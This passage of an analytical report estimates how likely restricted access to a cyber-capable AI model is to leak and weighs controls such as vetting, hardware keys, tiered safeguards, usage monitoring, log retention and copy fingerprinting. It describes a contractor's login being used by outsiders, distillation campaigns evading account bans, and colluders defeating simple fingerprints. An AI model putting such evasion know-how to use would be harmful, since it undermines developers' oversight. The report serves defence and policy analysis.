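Hagen also reported an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that the people who exposed these secrets were insiders who came across something they thought was wrong, not conspirators. Hagen accepted that an insider's leak still counts but thought the cases too different to support a single rate. In the Tuskegee study, for example, the researchers had published their work in medical journals all along.

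The cases are also a poor match for an AI programme because whistle-blowers need to be outraged enough to risk their careers, whereas somebody who lends a colleague a login may hardly think about it. For such casual sharing, 4 in a million is probably far too low.

### Leaks by people with security clearances

Data on American security clearances cover many more people, including those who never leaked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* put the number of people with clearances in October 2012 at 4.9 million. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in October 2019, but only 2.9 million of them had it.

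When an agency thinks someone has committed a crime by leaking its secrets, it can refer the matter to the Justice Department. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported an average of 39 referrals a year from 2009 to 2016, then 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018. The Intercept (2021) counted at least 334 during the first Trump administration. Dividing the earlier average by 4.9 million people gives about 8 referrals per million a year, and dividing the 2018 figure by the 2.9 million who had access that year gives about 31.

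Prosecutions are much rarer. The Washington Times (2017) counted at least eight under President Obama, or about one for every 40 referrals. That would be roughly 0.2 per million a year. *Federal Cases Involving Unauthorized Disclosures to the News Media* (Rottman, Noble and colleagues, 2019) lists 24 cases from 2009 to May 2019, but these include investigations that led to no charges and a few cases about reporters. A rate based on prosecutions mostly measures how often the government can find a leaker and wants a trial. In 2009 the FBI told Congress that most referrals contained too little information to open an investigation.

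Referrals are the better measure, though still a rough one. The Federation of American Scientists considered them a fair indication of the number of separate leaks each year, but agencies don't always make a referral in the year of the leak. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that many of the Trump administration's referrals were about leaks from the Obama years, so some of the jump in 2017 may reflect agencies' new eagerness to report leaks. Agencies also do not refer accidental or trivial disclosures.

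One person can cause several leaks. In January 2026 prosecutors charged Perez-Lugones with passing classified reports to a journalist. Southern Maryland News Net's *PG County Man Charged for Unlawful Transmission & Retention* lists five articles, published over about ten weeks, that allegedly drew on those reports. If leaks come in bursts like this, there are fewer leakers than leaks, and the wait for the first leak is longer than the average rate of leaks would suggest.

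The referrals also leave out most people who take secrets without going to the press. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) studied everyone publicly known to have been arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017 for removing Defense Department material. It found 83 people, about 2.6 a year, in a department with millions of staff. Money was the most common motive, followed by ideology. This rate is even lower than the one from referrals, but it includes only people who were caught and convicted.

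An engineer at a Glasswing partner is probably more likely to leak than the average clearance holder. Clearance holders go through a background investigation and can go to prison for leaking, and many of them rarely see anything a reporter would want. The engineer may not have been through a background check, and every login to Mythos is worth something to an outsider.

### Early looks at British economic statistics

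Clearance figures include only leaks that somebody noticed. In Britain, economists found signs of unreported leaks by looking at the price of the pound.

Until July 2017, ministers and officials could see important economic statistics 24 hours before the public. The number of people with early access to gross domestic product figures grew from 10 or 11 in 2006 to about 50 by 2015, and more than 100 people could see some of the other statistics. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, tested whether currency traders also seemed to know the numbers early.

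The study compared each published figure with forecasters' expectations and checked whether the pound had already moved in the direction the difference implied during the 90 minutes before publication. Six of the ten statistics it covered affected the pound. Officials saw four of these early: retail sales, consumer prices, industrial production and GDP. The other two were private business surveys that no official saw in advance.

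From January 2012 to June 2017, when some people had early access to official UK statistics, the pound began to move before figures for retail sales, consumer prices and industrial production were published. On average, 42% of its reaction came before publication, mostly in the last half hour. It did not move early for private surveys. After early access ended, the movement before official releases fell by about 94%.

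Forecasting skill alone probably doesn't explain the result, because traders are unlikely to have lost that skill in the month when officials lost their early access. This before-and-after comparison makes the study convincing. However, the later period contains only 30 releases of each statistic, so the 94% is imprecise. GDP also doesn't fit the pattern, since about 50 people saw it early but the researchers found no significant early movement.

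These prices can't give an exact leak rate, because they don't show how many people leaked or how often. But if only one person on a list of 100 leaked, and only once a year, the annual rate would be 1 in 100, over 300 times the highest clearance figure. The difference is plausible because the officials could sell their information quickly and anonymously, in a market where regulators did not police insider trading as they did for shares. Someone at a Glasswing partner who sold answers from Mythos through a private chat would be in a similar position. Clearance data may therefore be a poor guide to leaks for profit.

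### Breaches that involve another company

Figures on ordinary data breaches seem more relevant to companies like Glasswing's partners. The telecoms company Verizon publishes the best-known collection every year. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the latest edition covered more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Verizon (2026) noted that the data are from 2025, before Mythos.

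Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that third parties, such as suppliers or contractors, were involved in 48% of these breaches. The share was 30% in the previous edition and 15% in the one before, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* adds that attackers first got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of cases and by abusing a login in 13%.

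The 48% is the share of breaches that involved a third party, not the share of organisations that had a breach, so it is not a leak rate. About half of breaches could involve a third party whether 1,000 companies suffered 10 breaches or 500. Estimating q would also require knowing how many similar companies had no breach that year.

The share can still help correct an estimate that leaves out suppliers. If a developer has estimated q from its partners' own staff and systems, and third parties play a part in 48% of partners' leaks, the estimate covers only the other 52%. The true figure would be about 1.9 times as high, so an estimate of 1% would become 1.9%. This assumes that leaks from AI programmes resemble data breaches in general, which is doubtful, but the contractor's role in the Mythos case makes it unwise to leave suppliers out.

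### Microsoft's record as a yearly rate

Microsoft's programme for sharing details of security flaws early had one confirmed leak and two suspected ones between October 2008 and the end of 2025. Counting all three, that is 0.18 leaks a year, or one every five or six years.

Three events allow only a rough estimate of the leak rate. If leaks happen independently and at a steady rate, a count of three is compatible with an expected total of about 0.6 to 8.8 over the whole period. The 95% interval for the yearly rate is therefore roughly 0.04 to 0.52, or between one leak every 25 years and one every two years. Counting only the confirmed leak lowers the estimate to 0.06 a year, with an interval from almost zero to 0.33.

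Those intervals account only for chance variation in the number of leaks, not for doubt about whether the 2021 and 2025 leaks happened or the possibility that others went unnoticed. A partner that passed a description of a flaw to its government would leave little trace. Choosing Microsoft's programme may also push the estimate up, because the programme is famous partly for having leaked. A similar programme that had kept its secrets for 17 years would get little press and be less likely to come to mind as a comparison.

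Applying the rate to a programme of another size requires dividing it by the number of members. Microsoft's programme had 81 members in 2021 and has more than 100 now. With a rough average of 90, the rate per member, q, is 0.2% a year, a tenth of the 2% in the earlier example. It would be somewhat higher if the programme was much smaller in its first years.

Microsoft's partners also hold secrets for only part of each month, whereas a Glasswing partner holds them all year. If Microsoft's partners typically hold secrets for about five days a month, and a leak is equally likely on each of those days, the rate for continuous possession would be six times as high, or 1.2% a year. The five-day figure is a guess. With this adjustment, a q of 1% or 2% for Glasswing would be consistent with Microsoft's experience.

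### Shared causes and unequal people

Both formulas treat leaks as independent, but partners share suppliers, cloud platforms and login software, so one failure can expose many partners at once. Verizon's report used the compromise of Salesloft Drift, a sales tool, as a textbook case of a breach through a supplier. It exposed data at many of the companies using the tool.

When partners share a cause of leaks, a leak-free year is more likely, but a bad year can expose more partners. Suppose each of 200 partners has a 2% yearly risk of a leak. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 98%. If half of each partner's risk comes from a single supplier whose failure would expose all 200, that chance falls to 87%. On average, about four partners a year are exposed in both cases, but with the shared supplier there is a 1% chance each year that all 200 are exposed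 at once.

One leak can help cause another, as the breach at Mercor reportedly helped the Discord group. Launch announcements also attract attempts to gain unauthorised access, so the leak rate just after a launch is probably higher than the yearly average.

The calculation still works when some people are more likely to leak than others, because the programme's total rate is the sum of everyone's personal rates. For example, 8,000 people at 1 in 10,000 give the same total as 80 people at 1 in 100 and 7,920 who never leak. But unequal risk makes it hard to apply one group's average to another. POGO's *Championing Responsible National Security Policy* reported that the CIA made more than 64% of the leak referrals in the records POGO obtained, and the National Security Agency another 15%, although the CIA employs only a small fraction of all clearance holders. The CIA's secrets may attract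 more leaks, or the agency may report leaks more diligently, and someone at another agency can leak a CIA secret.

Because of the same inequality, quadrupling the number of partners could more than quadruple the leak rate if a developer starts with companies that have excellent security and later admits small hospitals and utilities. The rate could also rise less than fourfold if the newcomers have only a few users each. Reducing the number of users does little to prevent leaks if the users removed are the careful ones.

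### Leaks that nobody hears about

The more leaks stay hidden, the more a rate based on known leaks underestimates the true rate. If only a share d of leaks becomes public, the chance of hearing about at least one is 1 − exp(−npdt), which can be much smaller than the chance that one has happened.

Between April and early December 2026, Glasswing's partners accumulated at most about 110 organisation-years of access, and no known leak has come from any of them. At a q of 2%, one would expect about 2.2 leaks in that time, with only an 11% chance of none. If every leak became public, 2% would therefore start to look too high. But if only one leak in five becomes public, there would be a 64% chance of no publicly known leaks at the same q, and the record so far would be only weak evidence against it.

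Leaks can also go unreported because it takes time to catch leakers. Most of the people in the Defense Department study kept taking material for less than two years, and nearly all stopped or were caught within ten. Glasswing had existed for eight months by December, so even a leaker who will eventually be caught could easily still be active.

### How well Lindner's claim holds up

The table applies the various rates to the example programme, again with 40 users per organisation where the rate is per person.

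| Source of the rate | Yearly rate | Chance of a leak in a year, 50 organisations | Chance of a leak in a year, 200 organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grimes, lowest case | 4 per million people | 0.8% | 3% |
| Clearance referrals, 2009–2016 | 8 per million people | 2% | 6% |
| Clearance referrals, 2018 | 31 per million people | 6% | 22% |
| Grimes, highest case | 245 per million people | 39% | 86% |
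| Microsoft's record | 0.2% of members | 10% | 33% |
| Microsoft's record, adjusted for continuous possession | 1.2% of members | 45% | 91% |

With 50 organisations, the chance of a leak in the first year is below one half at every one of these rates, and the chance in the first two weeks is lower still. On this evidence, Lindner was wrong that a leak was bound to happen so soon. His claim is better supported for the larger programme over a longer period, though with 200 organisations the chance exceeds one half at only two of the six rates.

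The lower rates probably deserve less weight, because they come from people who would have faced prison or the end of a career, and from leaks that reached the public. Lending a login is easier, and the British statistics suggest that people leak much more often when they can make quick money. For an AI programme with ordinary corporate security, a yearly rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per person seems reasonable, but this is a judgement, because nobody has measured it. At that rate, a programme with 200 organisations would more likely than not have at least one leak a year.

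Uncertainty about the leak rate is a reason not to call a leak inevitable. Suppose a developer thinks each user's chance of leaking in a year is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. With 8,000 users, the first rate gives an 8% chance of a leak within a year and the second nearly 100%, so the developer should put the chance at about 54%. Averaging the two rates before calculating the chance would give 98%, which is far too high.

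Lindner also said of the Discord group's success that if a random online forum had got in, "it's already been breached by China". The argument has some force, because a state has more skill and patience than a group of hobbyists and would have found the same weakness easier to use. But that does not show that a state did use it, and even a high chance of some leak somewhere does not mean that it reached a particular government. Most of the leaks behind these rates reached the public through reporters or whistle-blowers. Estimating the chance that a state has gained access would require knowing how often states try to get into such programmes and how often they succeed, and states have good reason to hide both.

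## Limits on who gets in and what they can take

A developer can lower its leak rate by choosing partners carefully and by making logins hard to steal or share. It can also make each leak less harmful by limiting what users can do with a login and by keeping the model weights from partners.

Most public information about these controls dates from October 2026, when Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into the three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program and published requirements. When it expanded Glasswing in June, Anthropic wrote that each newcomer would have to meet "our security requirements", and in August it mentioned "strict security control requirements", but it gave no details either time. Existing members kept their old terms for the models they already used, so outsiders still don't know what Anthropic demanded of the roughly 200 organisations it had admitted by June.

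### Vetting the partner

Anthropic asks every organisation for its legal name, address and business registration number, and verifies the person applying. Organisations that want Red Team Access, the middle tier, must also prove that they do authorised attack work. A company's own testing team needs evidence of a security programme, such as a current certificate or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also provide evidence of its testers' skills, such as professional certifications. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and usually rejects LinkedIn profiles and screenshots.

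These checks should stop most impostors and shell companies, but one accepted proof looks weak. A testing firm can support its application with a single recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. Searchlight Cyber found its WordPress flaw with $25 of computing, so a patient criminal could now earn such a credit cheaply, but Anthropic doesn't promise to approve every firm that has one.

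Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the applicant to give up its access. The second check addresses the problem Microsoft had with China's reporting law. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. But it gives no thresholds, so a company in SK Telecom's position still could not predict Anthropic's decision. OpenAI also restricts higher-risk entities and jurisdictions, according to *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026).

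Vetting a company does little to stop an employee from sharing a login, so for its two higher tiers Anthropic requires partners to run background checks on staff. A check may find a fraud conviction, but the artists who gave the public access to Sora would probably have passed one.

### What partners sign

Contracts give an honest company reasons to supervise its staff. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, a customer may give access only to staff who need it. The customer must tell OpenAI in writing if the information in its application changes, and failing to do so is a material breach. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund.

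The terms of OpenAI's government programme also limit how contractors may use their access. A consultancy that has access for a ministry's project may not use it for its own corporate security or for other clients. This should prevent access from spreading through companies with many clients, but OpenAI would have trouble noticing a violation if the unauthorised work involved the same kind of testing as the ministry's project.

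When an Anthropic partner applies to serve clients with the model, a named company officer must sign off, and serving them without approval is grounds for removal. These rules work best on companies with a contract to lose and do much less to deter an employee who expects not to be caught.

### Users and their logins

Anthropic requires users in its two higher tiers to come from a named team, but this is hard to check because a company's own testing team has to give only its name, leader and approximate headcount. Anthropic therefore relies on the partner's administrator to know who belongs to the team.

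Anthropic's system enforces the limits of 75 and 25 users. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that access applies only to workspaces (separate areas of a customer's account) that an administrator has selected. All of an organisation's administrators count towards the limit, and if the organisation exceeds it, all its selected workspaces lose access until it removes someone. This keeps the number of accounts small, but several people can still share one.

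Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that an identity check connects an account to a real person when OpenAI grants access, and a login key protects the account each time that person logs in afterwards. Physical keys also make stolen accounts harder to resell, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. The alliance develops login standards, so it has an interest in promoting them, but its point is sound because a seller can't send the same physical key to hundreds of buyers.

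For individual members, OpenAI also turns off passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery, so a thief who takes over a member's email cannot use it to reset the login. But a member who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

Companies that use Daybreak Red, OpenAI's higher tier, must enforce single sign-on, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Employees then log in to OpenAI through their company account. When someone leaves, the employer can end their access to the model by closing that account, and doesn't have to remember to close a separate OpenAI login.

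In Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest tier, the API keys that programs use expire within seven days, and Anthropic plans to stop allowing them on 15 December 2026. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes the replacement, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's own login system and receives a short-lived credential with limited permissions.

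Short-lived keys can greatly reduce how long outsiders have access through stolen logins. In the earlier example with 8,000 users, a yearly leak rate of 1 in 10,000 and stolen logins that worked for two weeks, some outsider had access about 3% of the time. A key that expires after seven days has three and a half days left on average if a thief copies it at a random moment, which would reduce the figure to below 1%. This helps only against theft, because an employee who shares a key willingly can share next week's as well.

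### Devices, networks and the partner's word

The table shows what Anthropic required of each tier in early December.

| Control | Defense | Red Team | Specialized | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 | Anthropic's system |
| API keys | Expire within 7 days; banned from 15 December | Turned off | Turned off | Anthropic's system |
| Extra login step | Any kind; phishing-resistant from 15 December | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant | Partner's statement |
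| Company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Not required | Required | Required | Partner's statement |
| Single sign-on, malware protection on managed devices | Not required | Not required | Required | Partner's statement |

Anthropic's help page is inconsistent about API keys in the higher tiers. Its application instructions call for replacing the keys weekly, but its setup instructions require administrators to turn them off.

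Outbound network controls limit where a company's computers can send data. They make it harder for an intruder or a careless employee to copy thousands of stored answers to an outside server, but they don't stop anyone from photographing a screen. OpenAI's list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber instead limits where requests to the model can come from.

Anthropic can't easily see whether a partner's laptops have malware protection or whether the partner ran background checks, so it asks the partner to attest to both. A partner that attests falsely could lose its access, though Anthropic might discover this only after a leak. Comparisons of developers should therefore give less credit to a control that a partner promises than to one that the developer's own system enforces.

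### Restricting purposes and amounts

A developer can also limit what approved users do with the model. Anthropic adjusts its automatic blocks by access tier, and it tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage cyberattack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that, with no special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts (five per challenge) at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

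A stolen Defense login would therefore be much less useful for a complex attack than a stolen Red Team login. This supports having several tiers, since most security staff don't need the more dangerous one. Anthropic advises companies approved for more than one tier to keep each tier in its own workspace and to give most staff the lowest tier they need.

OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default. An administrator has to enable them for particular staff or projects, and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users have to switch them on before making a request. This prevents accidents, such as a company's customers getting help with attacks through its public chatbot. It would hardly slow down a thief with an approved login, who could also switch on reduced refusals.

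Anthropic's rules for products restrict users more effectively. By December the company was accepting applications for defensive products whose customers, like users of Claude Security, can't direct the model or see its raw output.

Usage limits mainly protect against distillation. Suppose a developer allowed each of a partner's 25 users 1,000 requests a day. Even if all of them conspired, they would need 640 days to collect 16 million exchanges, the number Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories in February. The same limit would barely hinder someone who wanted one working attack. The usage limits Anthropic publishes for individual plans don't provide this protection, because subscribers can buy more use after reaching them.

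### Keeping the weights out of partners' hands

Every control described so far can fail without the developer permanently losing control of the model, because partners have only hosted access. A contract is a poor substitute for hosted access when partners hold the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's published models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

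Managers of genetic data face a similar choice. The US archive dbGaP has long let approved researchers download individuals' data under agreements not to pass it on. Genomics England instead has researchers work inside its own system and reviews results before they take them out. A developer could hardly have people review every answer to Glasswing partners, who use the model on a huge scale. A product that returns only patches comes closer to Genomics England's approach, because it restricts in advance what users can take out.

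Hosting doesn't protect the weights from the developer's own staff, its cloud provider or hackers. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 5 is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

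Some relevant defences predate RAND's levels. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* described the company as already implementing two-party controls, under which no one can reach the most sensitive systems alone, so an insider needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague.

It is hard to say which RAND level today's developers have reached. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. For measures that reduce risk, including security against model theft, the median was 21%. But these scores measure how specific and complete the written commitments are, so a company with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened security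 around their most capable models in December 2026, but that alone does not show which attackers they could now stop.

### Contractors and outside testers

The published tier requirements apply to organisations that join Anthropic's programme, but not to contractors who test unreleased models for the company. Anthropic does not appear to have said what it has required of those contractors since the Discord group used a contractor's login in April.

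Contractors and outside evaluators may need more dangerous access than partners have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators sometimes use versions of a model that don't refuse requests, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. An attacker with a leaked login to such a version wouldn't need a jailbreak to get help from it. Some evaluators also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word and can help someone work out its size and design. An evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

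Charnock and colleagues think such leaks are unlikely and recommend safeguards that other industries use, though their recommendations don't show what AI developers actually do. Two fit the Mythos case well: temporary accounts that expire automatically, and least privilege, giving each person only the access their job requires. If the contractor's login had opened only the models its owner was testing, guessing Mythos's location wouldn't have helped unless that employee already had permission to use it.

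A developer doesn't run its contractors' computers, so it can't be sure they are free of malware or that only the right person is using them. It could have contractors work on machines it owns. Charnock and colleagues also mention on-site rooms for reading sensitive documents and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. These precautions suit a few evaluators handling design documents better than a firm with hundreds of people testing a model from home.

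A developer can let evaluators examine a model's internal workings without giving them the weights, by offering an interface that runs the analysis and returns the results. The two parties can also use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where they can combine a secret model and a secret test without either party seeing the other's secret. Enclaves require all parties to be online at once, and this kind of tool is too inefficient for routine use on large models.

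### What tight access costs

Checks on applicants delay defenders' access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand was slowing Red Team Access decisions in early December. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Approved organisations that use Mythos through an outside cloud wait about five more business days. In the meantime, qualified applicants get a lower tier, which they can use to help investigate an attack but often not to simulate one.

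The user limits can cause interruptions too. If an administrator adds a 26th person to a Specialized team during an emergency, the other 25 lose access until someone notices. Anthropic presumably chose to cut off access because a warning alone is easy to ignore.

Small organisations find it harder than large ones to get access and to control who has it. Red Team Access requires an Enterprise or API account. A small testing firm without one of the standard proofs must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. Team, a cheaper plan for small businesses, has the least precise controls, although these customers are the least able to supervise their users. It allows only Defense Access and turns it on for every user, so a small company can't give access to its one security engineer without also giving it to the accountant.

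Automated checks also reject legitimate applicants. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, support told a user that staff could not override or explain a failed verification, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Refusing appeals saves work and gives impostors fewer chances to experiment, but an honest researcher whose check failed because of a technical fault cannot correct it.

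Anthropic generally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. The data may include details of unfixed flaws, so a breach at Anthropic could expose many members' findings at once. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would reduce this risk.

Checking nationality would be harder than any of this. In June Anthropic had to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. The October rules would probably not have solved the problem. Anthropic verifies the person who applies for an organisation, but that organisation's administrator adds the other users. People who verify as individuals may use a driving licence, which often doesn't show citizenship. To comply with a similar order while keeping American users online, Anthropic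 would need proof of nationality from every user, or would have to trust employers to provide it. Even a perfect check would lock out many of a partner's engineers, and would not reveal whether any of the remaining users planned to share a login.

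## Detecting a leak, tracing its source and ending access

Checks on applicants can't show who will later share a login, so a developer also has to monitor how people use the accounts it has approved. Anthropic was doing this when Glasswing began, but the monitoring it described was designed to spot dangerous requests, so an outsider making harmless ones could easily have escaped notice.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how the company sorted hacking requests into three categories. It used probes, which are small classifiers that run on a model's internal activity.

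| Category | Example | Mythos Preview partners | Plan for models on general release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Writing a computer worm | Monitor only | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Monitor only | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Looking for flaws | Monitor only | No block announced |

Anthropic let all of these requests through because it had chosen the users and wanted them to be able to work. It made this exception only for hacking and kept real-time safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. In June, it also lifted the relevant safeguards for the trusted partners who received Mythos 5.

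The probes might have caught a criminal who used a stolen login to write a worm, but they would probably have missed the Discord group, which by its own account built simple websites. Partners' legitimate work would have triggered the two dual-use categories constantly, because partners were supposed to look for flaws and sometimes exploit them.

### Signs of a shared account

A developer needs a record of an account's normal use to tell whether the right person is using it. The developer can then look for logins from two distant cities within an hour, a sudden change of subject, or far more requests than the owner's project needs. None of these is proof, since people travel and change projects. In the Mythos case, the best clue may have been the first request for a model that the contractor's employee had no reason to use.

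A developer has to look at many requests together to see such signs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own.

Even a good alarm will mostly flag honest people, because few accounts are shared. Suppose that 8 of a programme's 8,000 users share their accounts in a given month, and that the alarm catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 7 shared accounts and 80 others, so only about one alert in twelve will be correct. False alarms are easier to check in a small programme. In this example, the developer could phone a partner about each of the 87 alerts, but with a million users and the same rates, it would have about 11,000 alerts a month.

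### How Anthropic noticed the distillation campaigns

In the best-documented example of detection from usage records, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories in February 2026. It gave a separate count for each laboratory and described some of the evidence.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
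| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, shared infrastructure and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as the network address it came from. Anthropic made these attributions itself, though it said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

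The laboratories' roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, as many as plenty of honest programmers send. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the harvesting requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic could recognise the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability.

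Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but did not say how many of its 13 million exchanges had taken place by then. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

This record gives little evidence of whether Anthropic would catch one borrowed login. When an engineer lets a friend use Mythos, there is no large group of matching accounts to detect, and no prompt repeated thousands of times. The friend may also need only a few answers, whereas a distiller needs enough to train a model.

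Request metadata should be more useful in a small programme. A developer with a few thousand approved users can record which devices and networks each normally uses, and ask about requests from any other device or network. This works less well against an insider who makes requests for an outsider from their usual device and network.

### Customers who want no logs

Many companies had bought Claude on terms called zero data retention, under which Anthropic discarded their prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic stopped offering this as standard for its Mythos-class models on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a retention period of 30 days. It gave the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work, a pattern that can't be detected if each request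 is deleted immediately.

Under the June rules, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

The Discord group reportedly had access for two weeks, so a 30-day log would have covered all of it. If someone lent out a login for six months before anyone noticed, the log would cover only the last 30 days. Help Net Security observed that Anthropic had argued for keeping data for a meaningful time but had not claimed that detection required exactly 30 days.

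Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to the policy because their prompts can contain privileged or confidential material. Each would have had to change contracts and tell its customers that Anthropic now held their data. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow.

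On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of recent activity for serious misuse, including signs of stolen logins, and alert the customer, whose staff investigate. An early version was due on 23 November. Metz reported that customers must still keep 30 days of data, and that the cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which scans the data in occasional 15-minute sessions. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the data behind it.

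This handles the privacy problem well. A bank's security staff already have permission to read its secrets, and they can ask the employee involved what happened. But it has drawbacks for catching leaks. The organisation that leaked has to investigate itself, and it may fear losing its access if it reports what it finds. A hospital with one security engineer may not have time to read the alerts. A dishonest administrator who controls the storage might be able to delete the evidence. Because Anthropic gets its own alert, it can at least ask the customer for an explanation.

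Separate storage could also make it harder to connect events at different companies. Anthropic found the distillation campaigns by comparing accounts, but in its announcement it didn't specify whether the new system can compare different customers' logs. It also didn't give the length of the rolling window, so outsiders can't judge how slowly an intruder would have to work to avoid detection.

OpenAI is working on a similar compromise called Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning without the prompts or answers.

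### Marks that distinguish copies

Usage logs can show which account somebody used, but they don't help trace a confidential report posted on a forum. To make such a report traceable, a developer can give each recipient's copy a fingerprint, which is a unique hidden mark.

Suppose a developer sends partners a report on an unfixed flaw. The developer finds six places in the text where either of two wordings would do, such as "big" or "large", and gives each partner a different combination. Six places allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, enough for 50 partners. Eight allow 256, enough for 200 partners, and thirteen allow 8,192, enough for 8,000 users. If a leaked extract includes only three of the eight places, it still narrows the source to about 25 of the 200 partners.

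Such marks survive when someone copies a text, but not when someone describes its contents in their own words. The forum post that broke the PHP embargo contained no technical details, so a fingerprint in the wording of the original reports would not have appeared in it. The mark also has to differ between recipients. The packet that Luigi Auriemma recognised in the Windows exploit of 2012 could not identify the leaker, because every recipient had the same one. Even a perfect fingerprint shows only whose copy got out, and a hacker may have stolen that copy.

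Recipients who compare their copies can defeat a simple fingerprint. Suppose partner 37 has the combination 100101 (37 in binary) and partner 44 has 101100. Their reports differ in wording at the third and sixth places. If they choose the wording that stands for 0 in both places, the leaked report carries 100100, the fingerprint of partner 36, who had nothing to do with the leak.

### Codes that survive collusion

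The colluders in this example could not change the other four marks because their copies were identical at those points, so comparing them did not reveal the marks. Researchers call this limit on colluders the marking assumption. A collusion-resistant code uses enough marks that some of those the colluders share will survive, and arranges them so that an innocent recipient's marks are very unlikely to match those in the leaked copy.

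The first fairly practical code of this kind, developed by Boneh and Shaw in the late 1990s, had a length that grew with c⁴ log n, where n is the number of recipients and c is the number of colluders. According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), Tardos reduced this to c² log n and proved that no code's length can grow more slowly than the square of c.

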